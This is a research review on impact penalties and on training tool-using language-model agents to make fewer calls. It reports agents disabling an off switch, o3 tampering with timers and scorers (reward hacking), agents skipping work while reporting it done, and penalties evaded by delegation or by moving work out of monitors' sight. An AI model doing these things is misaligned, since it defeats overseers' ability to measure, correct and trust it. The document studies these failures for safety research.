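The flower goal made the invented example easy because it refers to the vase. More surprisingly, *Conservative Agency* reports that the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues gave their agents 30 goals, each assigning a random reward to every state of the grid, and tested them in five worlds. An agent could wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. The agents saw a reward of 1 for completing the task, but not the penalty of 2 that the researchers recorded for the side effect.

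The ordinary agent caused the side effect in the first three worlds. The full version of AUP got the best outcome in all five worlds, and in the crate world five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so protecting a few arbitrary goals also protects the ones the designers forgot to mention.

The off switch was the hardest test. An agent penalized only for losses of ability disabled the switch. A simpler version of AUP that did not look ahead also failed, because the switch takes two steps to act, and in the first step disabling it looks only slightly different from waiting. The full version avoided this problem by simulating several steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. AUP's best results therefore depended on a kind of world model that a resource-use penalty does not need. Nobody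 has such a model of a company's computer network.

The result also depended on the penalty weight, λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never ended the episode by reaching the goal. Ending the episode removes all ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ and the net reward, 1 − λ, is negative.

### Side effects in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, earns reward for building patterns in marked areas or removing red ones, and then leaves through an exit. Green patterns often stand in the way. They don't affect the reward, but the side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed them, compared with how the board would have developed if the agent had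 done nothing.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained ordinary agents under some time pressure, because future rewards lost 3% of their value with each step and an agent that left a level sooner could start earning rewards on the next. Early in training, side effects fell by 30–50% as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better and more efficient, but they didn't become any safer.

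This fits a limited form of the exposure argument. Once the aimless actions are gone, the remaining damage comes from actions that help with the task. For example, one type of level has a fragile green region and a yellow region that repairs itself after a disturbance. Walking through the green region is much easier, so an agent whose goal is to reach the exit quickly goes that way.

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied how side effects vary with other measures of an agent's behaviour. They trained agents with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, for 5, 10 or 30 million steps, and added an agent that acted at random. Each agent played 13,000 episodes across 13 levels of difficulty. They scored side effects from 0, if the agent left the green cells alone, to 1, if it destroyed them all.

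Longer episodes had more side effects, as did episodes in which the agent explored more of the board. For PPO, side effects correlated more strongly with exploration than with length. These are the most favourable results here for a penalty on steps, but they are only correlations between episodes. Burden and colleagues note that the very short episodes are those in which the solution was easy to find. A hard level can cause both a long episode and a lot of damage, in which case penalising steps would not make the level any safer.

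An agent can be safe because it barely acts or because it acts well, and we can't tell which from a low step count alone. The DQN agent with the least training had the lowest average side-effect score, 0.23, but completed only 4% of its tasks. The PPO agent with the most training averaged 0.24 and completed 71%. The random agent averaged 0.69. PPO agents did the most damage in episodes with middling rewards and less in those with low or high rewards. Burden and colleagues tentatively attribute this to agents that only partly know what to do.

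Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained SafeLife agents with AUP on top of PPO, using a single auxiliary goal derived from random exploration of the boards. The AUP agent caused 28% of the side effects that ordinary PPO did on an easy building task, about 75% on a removal task, and 63% on a harder building task. On a building task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward than ordinary PPO.

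The agent that took fewer steps was not always the less destructive one. On the harder building task, the AUP agent settled at about 780 steps per episode and ordinary PPO at 472. On the task with random cells, the AUP agent needed 67% as many steps as PPO. A penalty on steps would therefore have favoured PPO, the more destructive agent, on the first task and AUP on the second. The first comparison is less clear because the AUP agent also earned less reward there, and some of its extra steps may have been wasted.

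In these comparisons, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same boards used in training. Separate runs on the easy building task used a new board for every episode. Side effects tended to rise as the number of boards increased, but even the worst AUP setting caused less damage than PPO. Each AUP run took eight GPU-hours, compared with six for PPO.

### Which failures carry over

Impact measures have well-known ways of going wrong, and a resource-use penalty shares only some of them.

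Some formal measures of impact can give an agent a reason to obstruct other people. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When they penalized the agent for departures from the starting state, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. Wainwright and Eckersley report that a simple penalty of this kind taught agents in SafeLife to destroy the sources of new cells. A penalty on the number of calls an agent makes gives it a reason to obstruct someone only if that person makes its own work longer, since other people's activities don't otherwise add to the count. For example, if a colleague keeps editing the same files and forces the agent to redo five calls of work, the agent can save four calls by using one to lock the colleague out.

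Another problem is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to get back to the baseline. In a second environment, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, so the vase broke, some versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline in AUP avoids this because it compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. An agent penalized for each call can't reduce its total by undoing things, because undoing them takes more calls.

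That holds for any resource the developers count as it is used, but not if they check only the balance at the end of the run. An agent penalized for the net drop in an account's balance can offset its spending by claiming a refund or by signing up for free credit in its user's name, so the penalty encourages it to acquire resources.

Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later, so it has no reason to close the door. A penalty on steps is worse here, because closing the door takes an extra step.

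Both kinds of penalty can favour inaction even when it is dangerous, as when doing nothing would crash a car on a motorway. Measuring against a baseline of inaction can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driving agent on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed in the baseline anyway. Zero resource use is a clearer baseline than "doing nothing", but it is no safer. For example, an agent monitoring a long data transfer makes fewer calls if it doesn't check whether the transfer is still working.

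Delegation affects AUP and resource counts in similar ways. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review an argument that an agent can get around a penalty on its own gains in ability by creating a second agent, which becomes powerful while the first one's abilities stay the same. This works only if the first agent doesn't control the second once it starts to act. It doesn't work against penalties on losses of ability, which still apply if the second agent gets in the way of the first. A count of calls has the same weakness, because an agent can use one call to start a helper that makes forty. Developers who can log the helper's calls can add them to the total.

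Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. A thousand runs of five calls each may individually appear to use few resources but together fill a shared disk.

A simple count of calls is more robust in one respect than a penalty based on the agent's own estimate of its impact. An agent that estimates its own impact has an incentive to change its model of the world until its actions seem harmless, and Naiff and Goel consider this incentive stronger than the usual one to tamper with a reward. The software around the agent counts the calls, so the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. To evade it, the agent would have to interfere with the counter or move its work elsewhere.

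### Choosing the weight

The usual advice for setting the weight on impact is to start with it so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, and for some tasks there may be no safe range.

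Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes the effects of varying the side-effect penalty in SafeLife. In the pattern-removal task, small penalty weights made little difference to performance or safety. Performance fell quickly once the weight (λ) reached about 0.35, but side effects dropped to near zero only at higher weights, when the agent had stopped attempting the task. Between those points, both performance and safety were worse. The researchers found no weight that gave a good compromise between the two.

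Pattern creation had a smoother trade-off, but no weight produced an agent that was both safe and effective. The overall score for that task was

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than an agent would score by standing still for 1,000 steps. The formula scores speed and safety separately. Finishing 500 steps early adds 12.5 points, and a side-effect score of just over 0.06 cancels that gain.

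AUP has a similar limit. On the easy building task, the agent became more cautious when Turner and colleagues raised the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and at still higher weights it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP formula to language-model agents and adjusts the weight as the agent acts, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones.

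This kind of correction works only if a high enough weight makes the agent safer. A penalty on steps does that only by stopping the agent altogether. In the room with the vase, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the harmful route's advantage from 0.02 to 0.10. A developer who saw the broken vase and raised the penalty would make the problem worse, until the penalty reached 0.25 and no route was worth taking.

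### What "weak impact regulariser" can mean

Increasing λ strengthens a resource-use penalty but does not make it measure what AUP measures, as the vase and box examples show. The phrase could therefore mislead readers by suggesting that the penalty is a weak form of AUP.

A resource-use penalty can defensibly be called a weak impact regulariser in a more modest sense if, on a given set of tasks, agents trained with it cause fewer side effects than agents trained without it and complete about as many tasks. The second condition excludes agents that are harmless because they do nothing. Whether a penalty meets this standard depends on the tasks as much as on the penalty. It probably would where agents tend to act aimlessly, as the SafeLife agents did early in training, and where the faster way to complete a task is no more harmful than the slower one. It may well increase the damage where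 avoiding side effects takes extra steps.

Testing this would require training agents with different per-step penalties and measuring their side effects, much as the SafeLife sweep did for a side-effect penalty. The closest result comes from the sweep's navigation levels, where the researchers also varied how steeply the agents discounted future reward, which changes how much they gain by hurrying. Weights & Biases reports that the discount rate had only a weak effect on the overall score, and that the agents did not reliably learn to avoid the fragile green region under any setting.

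## What happens when language-model agents are trained to use fewer calls

The SafeLife agents moved around a small grid, but most resource-use penalties today apply to language models that call tools. Several research groups have trained such models to make fewer calls. Their experiments show that a penalty can greatly change an agent's behavior and can go wrong in several ways, but they provide little direct evidence about side effects.

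### How many calls agents make without a charge

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer chemistry questions with tools such as molecular databases and property calculators. In one version, the reward depended only on how many of the needed calls the model made. That model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although the questions required 3.15 on average. Half of its calls went to a tool it had already used, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without giving an answer.

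This is an extreme case, because that reward encouraged extra calls as well as leaving out a penalty for them. Each extra call could cover another one the question required, and never answering didn't lower the reward. When Dariani and colleagues also rewarded precision, the share of the model's calls that the question required, the average fell to about 3.1 calls and every run finished within its budget.

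Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, give a better picture of ordinary waste. They collected 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion weights, on GAIA, a set of questions that require many steps of searching, reading and calculating. Another language model reviewed the runs call by call and judged 68% of the calls removable, meaning the agent could have skipped them or merged them with a neighbouring call and still had the evidence for its answer. In one run, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. Six of the agent's searches in that run returned a link to the table with the figures it needed, but it never opened the link.

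Most of the runs with removable calls contained calls that added no new information, and 42% of those runs ended in a wrong answer. The figure was 68% for runs in which the agent repeated an earlier call almost exactly. The repetition doesn't necessarily cause the wrong answer, since an agent that is already struggling may be more likely to repeat itself.

### Ways to charge for calls

The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for making few calls to the reward for a correct answer. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, tried this and found that the model earned more by cutting its calls without getting the answer right. Their method, OTC-PO, multiplies the two parts instead. When the question takes at least one call, the reward is

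R = correct × sin(π × m / (m + n))

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the number of calls in the run, and n is the fewest calls in any correct run the model has produced for that question. The sine equals 1 when m equals n and falls as m rises above n. A wrong answer scores zero however few calls the run used.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at one question. Three give the right answer, after 3, 6 and 12 calls, and the fourth gives a wrong answer after 2. Here n is 3, the fewest calls in a correct run, so the three correct runs score 1.00, 0.87 and 0.59. The wrong run scores 0. The average of all four is 0.61, so training makes the 12-call run slightly less likely even though its answer was right.

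*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for web-research agents, also compares each run with the correct run that made the fewest calls, but its penalty curve is steeper. The factor for calls is 2 / (1 + e^δ), where δ is the number of excess calls divided by the number of calls in that correct run. The 6-call run has δ = 1 and gets 0.54, and the 12-call run gets 0.09. A second factor of the same shape penalizes the text the model generates, including its reasoning. If the model also generated twice as much text in the 6-call run as in the shortest correct run, the score would fall to 0.29.

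In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) object to combining correctness and efficiency in a single score. The problem comes from dividing score differences by their spread, a step that Cursor omits. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the spread, so a small penalty on calls hardly affects training. A large penalty does affect it, but also discourages calls the model needs. When every answer in a group is right, however, the same division magnifies small penalties.

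Their method, HDPO, keeps two separate scores. One compares all the runs on correctness. The other compares only the correct runs with each other, using

efficiency = 1 / (calls + 1)

and has a weight of 0.15, against 1 for correctness. If fewer than two runs are correct, efficiency has no effect. In the example group, the 6-call run has an efficiency of 0.14, a little below the average of 0.16 for the three correct runs. That lowers its training signal by about 0.03, from 0.58 to 0.55. The 12-call run keeps a signal of 0.41. Training therefore makes all three correct runs more likely, whereas OTC-PO would discourage the longest.

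OTC-PO, SlimSearcher and HDPO all take their standard from the agent's own runs. CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, sets a reference budget for each task before training begins. A language model takes a known successful run, reduces it to the steps the answer requires, counts them, and lists the evidence those steps should turn up. Another check then looks for reasons why the budget might be too low. The cost of a run is

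u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − share of evidence found)

so a repeated call counts twice, and missing evidence counts as if the agent had spent more. The reward is

R = V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − u)]

where V is 1 for a correct answer, and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1 and equals 0 at 0. A wrong answer gets partial credit for the evidence it found, but never enough to outscore a right one. This is the version with no instruction about effort. Users can also add a tag to the prompt that asks for low or high effort, and during training a call is dearer under the low-effort tag and cheaper under the high-effort one.

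With a budget of 4 calls, the 6-call run uses 1.5 times that number. If it found all the evidence, it scores 0.77 with no repeated calls and 0.68 with one.

| Method | Standard for the number of calls | 3 calls | 6 calls | 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC-PO | Fewest calls in any correct run so far | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| SlimSearcher (calls only) | Fewest calls in a correct run in the group | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
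| HDPO (training signal) | Average efficiency of the group's correct runs | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| CARE-PO | Budget of 4, fixed before training | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The HDPO figures are on a different scale from the others because they already measure how far a run is above its group's average.

### How far calls fell

All four methods cut calls substantially. Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model to answer factual questions with a search engine. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one page, a model trained with an existing method that doesn't penalize searches averaged 3.74 searches out of a maximum of 4. Training with OTC-PO, which does penalize them, cut this by 73.1%, to about 1, while accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.6%. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole reduction. When OTC-PO used the same algorithm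 as the comparison model, it cut searches by 61% and kept accuracy at 38.3%.

Yan and colleagues worked with a model that answers questions about images and can run code or search the web. In their main comparison, HDPO lowered the model's tool use from 98% to 2%. Accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points higher on each of five benchmarks than without the efficiency score. They attribute this gain to removing distracting tool outputs. With SlimSearcher, Xie and colleagues reduced the rounds of tool calls by 17–58% on four sets of research questions. On GAIA, one of their agents went from about 21 rounds to 11, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 71%.

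Under CARE-PO's low-effort setting, the 27B model cut its calls on GAIA from 10.7 to 5.2, and its success rate rose from 51% to 57%. The 9B model went from 8.3 calls to 3.4 with no significant change in success. Training mattered more than the instruction to use fewer calls. When Ye and colleagues gave the same low-effort tag to the untrained 9B model, it still made 7.0 calls, and its success rate fell by 3 percentage points.

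More than half of the reduction in calls came from fewer runs reaching the 20-call cap. The untrained 9B model reached the cap in 15.6% of runs, often by repeating the same call, and nearly all of those runs failed. After training, only 1.4% of runs reached it. Calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the agent answered correctly in every run both before and after training.

### Calls the agents needed

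By the reviewing model's labels, 21% of the calls that CARE-PO removed from the 9B agent were necessary, while 58% were repeats and 20% added no information. The loss of accuracy was clearest on four other sets of questions, most of which take only two facts to answer and so leave few wasted calls to remove. There the low-effort 9B agent made 23% as many calls as the untrained model. Its accuracy fell on all four sets, including a drop from 75.8% to 63.2% on one. The 27B agent, which cut its calls less, had no significant loss of accuracy.

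OTC-PO had a similar problem on questions outside its training set. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, the 7B model's searches fell from 3.6 to 0.8 and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. On a much easier set of trivia questions, the same model cut its searches from 3.4 to 0.4 without losing accuracy. In preliminary tests on competition mathematics, a smaller model ran less code and solved 20% of the problems, down from 26.7%.

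HDPO avoids some of this by ignoring efficiency when hardly any run succeeds, but its results still depend on how heavily efficiency is weighted. When Yan and colleagues raised that weight from 0.15 to 0.20, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks. On one, it fell below what the model had reached with no efficiency score.

Instructions to use fewer tools can cause the same problem without any training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Each call saved per task lowered a 4B model's accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, while a 70B model lost almost no accuracy. The models seem to have had the information they needed to choose better, because a simple classifier that read a model's internal activations before it answered could usually predict whether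 the task required a tool. When Sun and colleagues used that prediction to steer the models, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

One remedy is to reduce the charge on questions the agent finds hard. Chen and colleagues multiply the ordinary reward by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × excess calls)

where d is the share of the group's runs that failed and β sets the strength of the charge. With an invented β of 0.1, a run with three excess calls keeps 81% of its reward if a quarter of the group failed, and 94% if three quarters failed. At least two of the 16 runs in each group also have to work without tools, so that training has some evidence of whether the model can manage alone.

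A 7B model trained to use fewer calls made 2.1 calls on average per factual question, compared with 2.9 after ordinary training, and answered more accurately. Its accuracy also rose on mathematics, but the number of calls stayed at about one, so fewer calls can't explain that gain. The training method also changes how much the model learns from individual words, which may account for some of the improvement.

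Reducing the penalty for calls on hard questions makes it a weaker deterrent there. Penalizing only successful runs, as OTC-PO, SlimSearcher and HDPO all do, has the same effect.

Another remedy is to allow some slack. In a framework called PROVE, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, set a budget of the number of calls the task requires plus half as many again, rounded up. A task that requires four calls has a budget of six, and only calls beyond the sixth reduce the reward. They then trained a 4B model with this budget, with no slack, and with no charge at all:

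| Test | Charge with slack | No charge | Charge without slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn function calling | 29.0 | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| Customer-service tasks | 28.6 | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| General tool-use skills | 78.2 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three tests, a penalty without slack was worse than no penalty. This result comes from a single small model, but it fits the pattern in the other studies. Even an agent that does well needs some calls to gather information before it acts.

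### Call-count collapse

The most extreme failure is call-count collapse, in which an agent trained with an efficiency reward stops calling tools. Ye and colleagues saw this when they trained the 27B model with their own implementation of OTC-PO as a baseline. After about 300 training steps, the model averaged 0.01 calls per run. In a longer training run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training questions fell. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse.

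OTC-PO can push an agent in this direction because it scores runs against n, the lowest call count it has seen, which never rises during training. Suppose that in the example with four attempts, the model later guesses the right answer after a single call. The value of n would drop from 3 to 1. The score for the 3-call run would fall from 1.00 to 0.71, and the score for the 6-call run from 0.87 to 0.43, although neither run is any worse. Training would then favour shorter runs, making it more likely that another lucky guess lowers n again.

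Once every run in a group makes no calls, the agent can't easily learn to search again, because the group contains no run in which a search helped.

CARE-PO has safeguards against both stages. The budget stays the same even if the agent's runs get shorter. A correct guess with no calls gets no bonus for making few calls, because the missing evidence counts as one full budget. It scores 1.00, the same as a run that used its whole budget and found all the evidence. Ye and colleagues also add a known successful run to every group, so there is always one run with tool calls to compare against.

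With these safeguards, the 27B model settled at about three calls per run in the longer training run, and fewer than 1% of its runs made no calls. It also learned to adjust its number of calls to the task. Towards the end of the standard training run, its successful runs averaged 2.6 calls on tasks with a budget of 3, and 3.5 on tasks with a budget of 4 or 5.

It is less clear which safeguard made the difference, because Ye and colleagues did not test the fixed budget or the added run separately. They did test the model without the penalty for missing evidence, and removing it mainly increased the number of calls in unsuccessful runs. SlimSearcher also takes its standard from the agent's own runs, yet its agents still made dozens of calls on the hardest questions, so a moving standard does not always lead to collapse. The fixed budget works only for tasks that a program can grade and that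 have a successful run to start from.

A collapsed agent is safe only in the way that the SafeLife agents that stopped moving were.

### Charging for need

The methods so far charge for the number of calls. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, charge for calls that the question does not require:

R = correct − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

A separate language model judges each call by whether a competent model could answer the question without that tool, regardless of how many times the agent has already used it. If the 6-call run consisted of searches for an obscure fact, all six would probably count as necessary and the run would score 1. If the agent made the same six searches during an algebra problem, the run would score −2, even with the right answer.

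Yang and colleagues designed the tool-necessity reward to stop models from calling tools in response to irrelevant cues. They trained a 7B model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and added a meaningless label resembling a web index's reference number to every factual question. The model learned to associate the label with searching. It searched on 40% of school mathematics problems when they carried the label, compared with 1% of the same problems without it. When trained with the tool-necessity reward, the model searched on 0.2% of the problems with or without the label, and its accuracy on the labelled problems was 93%, compared with 83% without the reward.

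The experiment ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps. It also measured the reward's effect on mathematics problems, where searching is never necessary, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well. The experiment is still useful for judging whether restraint lasts beyond training, because the habit of searching had become attached to a label unrelated to the need to search. A habit of restraint could become attached to the wrong thing in the same way.

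A penalty for unnecessary calls depends on whether the task requires a call, rather than on how much harm the call could do, as a risk-weighted penalty would. Under this reward, an agent loses 0.5 for a pointless but harmless search and nothing for deleting a database if the task requires it.

### What this means for safety

These results bear most directly on the claim that agents trained to use fewer resources will also do so in new situations. CARE-PO trained its agents on only 300 tasks, and they made fewer calls on five sets of questions they had not seen. But the tools were the same throughout, and the 9B agent also skipped calls on questions where it needed them.

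The claim that fewer calls mean fewer side effects is harder to assess, because most of the agents had no way to do much damage. They searched the web, read pages, looked up molecules, cropped images, or ran calculations in a closed environment, and skipping a web search, for example, removes very little risk.

The kinds of calls that disappeared give indirect evidence both for and against a safety benefit. CARE-PO mostly removed repeated calls and endless loops, and an agent that can send payments or restart servers would be safer without those. But it also removed checks. In one example, the untrained 27B model took 15 calls to find a figure from a clinical trial. The high-effort agent took 7, including 4 to check the trial's identifier and the data field. The low-effort agent took 3 and skipped those checks. All three got the right answer, so the checks turned out to be unnecessary, but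 the agents couldn't have known that beforehand.

Some of these methods define precautions as waste. The model that reviewed the GAIA runs counted a call as removable if it confirmed something the agent already had enough evidence for. The judge in the tool-necessity experiment was instructed to treat double-checking as unnecessary. That may be sensible for trivia questions, but an agent about to overwrite a file should check that it has the right one.

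PROVE comes closest to a setting in which side effects could occur. Abdelaziz and colleagues built 20 simulated services with 343 tools, including a bank, an email account, a file system and smart-home devices. Within a run, transfers change account balances and edits to files persist. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on about 13,500 examples, and all four improved on all three tests, though one gain was only 0.1 points. They report how well the models completed tasks, but not what else the models changed in the process.

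Under the reward formula, a side effect could go unpunished. Suppose a task requires four calls, one of which transfers money, and the agent makes the transfer twice. Its five calls are within the budget of six, so there is no efficiency penalty. Both transfers are valid calls to the right tool, and the agent has covered every required step. It therefore gets the full reward of 1.30, although the user has paid twice. With four identical transfers, the agent would go one call over budget and lose about 0.01. An extra balance check would have the same effect on the reward as an extra payment. SlimSearcher's formula has a separate weight for each type of tool, which developers could use to penalize calls to dangerous tools more heavily, but Xie and colleagues set every weight to 1.

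These experiments provide even less evidence about acquisition. PROVE gives every run its own copy of the services and resets them afterwards, so an agent cannot carry a password or an account from one run to the next. The question-answering agents had little to acquire beyond information.

None of these experiments trains agents under a resource-use penalty and then measures side effects or acquisition. PROVE's services would suit such a test because they always start from a known state. Researchers could train one agent with the efficiency penalty and another without it, then compare every account, inbox and folder with what the task required, counting only tasks that both agents completed. To test acquisition as well, they would need to leave something worth keeping in the environment, such as a spare login, and let it persist between runs.

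## Whether cost penalties lead to evasion and concealment

A falling call count can mean that an agent does less, or only that the developers count less of what it does. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare 40 supplier invoices with the matching orders and correct any mistakes, and training has charged the agent for every call. A thrifty agent opens each order once instead of twice. But an agent can also lower its count in other ways:

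- It moves the work to something the developers don't count, such as one long script or a second agent.
- It interferes with the counter.
- It checks ten invoices and reports that all 40 match.
- It checks all 40, changes three of them, and reports only that the job is finished.

An agent could pick up any of these habits without intending to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever scored well, for whatever reason.

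### Work that moves off the meter

An agent can reduce its calls from five to one by joining five shell commands into a single script that changes the same files. This isn't deceptive, and developers often want it. But it makes the agent harder to supervise, because a person who approves each call sees one request instead of five and can't step in between commands.

Delegation has the same effect if the count leaves out the helper's calls. So does reasoning, since an agent penalized only for calls can try to work out what it would otherwise look up. SlimSearcher's penalty on text covers this reasoning, but not the computation inside the network that produces each token.

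OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that a larger model does more computation per token, which leaves more room for thinking that never appears in its chain of thought. This matters for monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the observer can see. The researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of training compute. They found that instead of running a model at low reasoning effort, developers could run a smaller one at higher effort, losing a little capability but making the reasoning easier to monitor. A developer who wanted only to minimise tokens would choose the larger model.

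Neither this evidence nor Cursor's anecdote about reasoning in code comments establishes that a penalty causes agents to move their work. A proper test would train agents with and without the penalty, then record their processor time, the data they read and write, and the calls their helpers make. If the penalty reduced the agents' own calls but not the other measures, the work would probably have moved.

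### Interfering with the measurement

The best-documented cases of tampering come from tests of finished models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast program. The model interfered with the timing and took the answer from the scoring system instead of computing it, so its program appeared to run almost instantly. In another task, it changed how the scorer compared answers so that any answer would pass, which also let it skip a demanding calculation.

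METR found such behaviour in only 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and o3 did it in every run of one task. The model could see the entire scoring code in the second set, and METR suggests that this made the code easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. But those tasks may also have been harder, and they used different supporting software.

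These cases differ from a resource-use penalty in two ways. Speed was the goal of the task, whereas a penalty lowers the agent's reward as it uses more resources in its own work. The models also received no reward for their test scores, so METR treats the cheating as a habit they probably learned in training. The cases show that a capable model will sometimes tamper with a clock it can reach, but not how often an agent would tamper with a call counter that runs on another machine.

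At least some of the time, o3 could identify that its plan went against the user's intention. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the speed task followed that intention, it answered "no" every time. Yet it made little attempt to hide the plan, which it described in its reasoning and in code comments. A model can therefore tamper without intending to deceive the user, though the resulting score still misleads anyone who relies on it.

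Instructions made little difference. METR added various requests to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists a reward-hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance, but the request didn't stop the reward hacking.

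### Work skipped and reported as done

The clearest evidence on skipped work comes from penalties on the length of a model's text. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained models on mathematics problems with the reward

R = correct × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem. The function σ is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, with a value of 0.5 at the average length. When the penalty weight α is 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. A wrong answer gets 0, so even the longest correct answer scores higher.

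At that weight, a 7B model's output on school mathematics fell from 1,547 tokens to 133, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 84%. On competition problems, where less of the output was unnecessary, output fell by only about a third. Accuracy dropped sharply when Arora and Zanette also divided score differences by their spread, the step that Cursor omits.

In 2026, a two-person team used the same reward to look for side effects of length penalties. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, on Arora and Zanette's problem set, with eight attempts at each problem. They also examined the 7B model that Arora and Zanette had trained. The strongest penalty they tried cut Qwen's output to about 15% of its original length. After training at α = 0.4, Qwen's accuracy held up on a recent mathematics competition.

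Qwen did worse on a dull task after training with the penalty. The team asked it to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word. The original model recited the text word by word and gave the right count in 94% of 100 attempts, compared with 84% for the model trained with the penalty. The team puts the difference at about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no errors. When the team told it to work step by step, it went back to reciting each word.

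The other example involved refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The team asked the model to move one function out of a larger block of code and return the complete, working result. The most heavily penalized version of Qwen wrote the new function correctly and copied the block up to where the function had been, but it often stopped there and left out the rest of the block.

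On the two tasks where this happened most, none of the missing code needed a change. When the team reordered the code so that a later part did need one, the model's performance recovered fully. The team concludes that the model still did the essential work and skipped only the copying. That fairly describes the model's skill, but a user who pasted the answer over the original file would delete working code. A length penalty could therefore cause a side effect without the agent taking any additional action.

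The team also had a second model read Qwen's chain of thought for signs that it was about to leave code out. The second model couldn't detect the omissions, because Qwen never wrote about the decision. There is no sign that Qwen intended to deceive, and it didn't explicitly claim to have checked every word or copied every function. But a user would reasonably take a count of zero errors to mean that Qwen had checked.

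Agents can also skip real work when tool calls are rewarded instead of penalized. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents in *Proof-of-Use* whose training rewarded correctly formatted tool calls along with correct answers. Some agents learned to make calls and then ignore the results, so changing the returned material didn't change their answers. A reward based only on the format of a call and the final answer doesn't measure whether the agent did the work in between. Adding a penalty on calls then gives the agent a reason to skip that work.

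### What shorter reasoning admits

An agent penalized for the amount of text it writes may also do all the work but write less about it. It need not intend to deceive here either, since an accurate account uses tokens and often doesn't improve the chance of success.

To test whether shorter reasoning was also less open, the 2026 team gave their models 5,000 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the team checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

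The team counted reasoning as faithful only if another language model judged that it used the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose roughly linearly as the penalty shortened the models' reasoning. It also rose with larger penalties and more training. The team measured the reduction in length on mathematics problems, so the shortening wasn't limited to the hinted questions.

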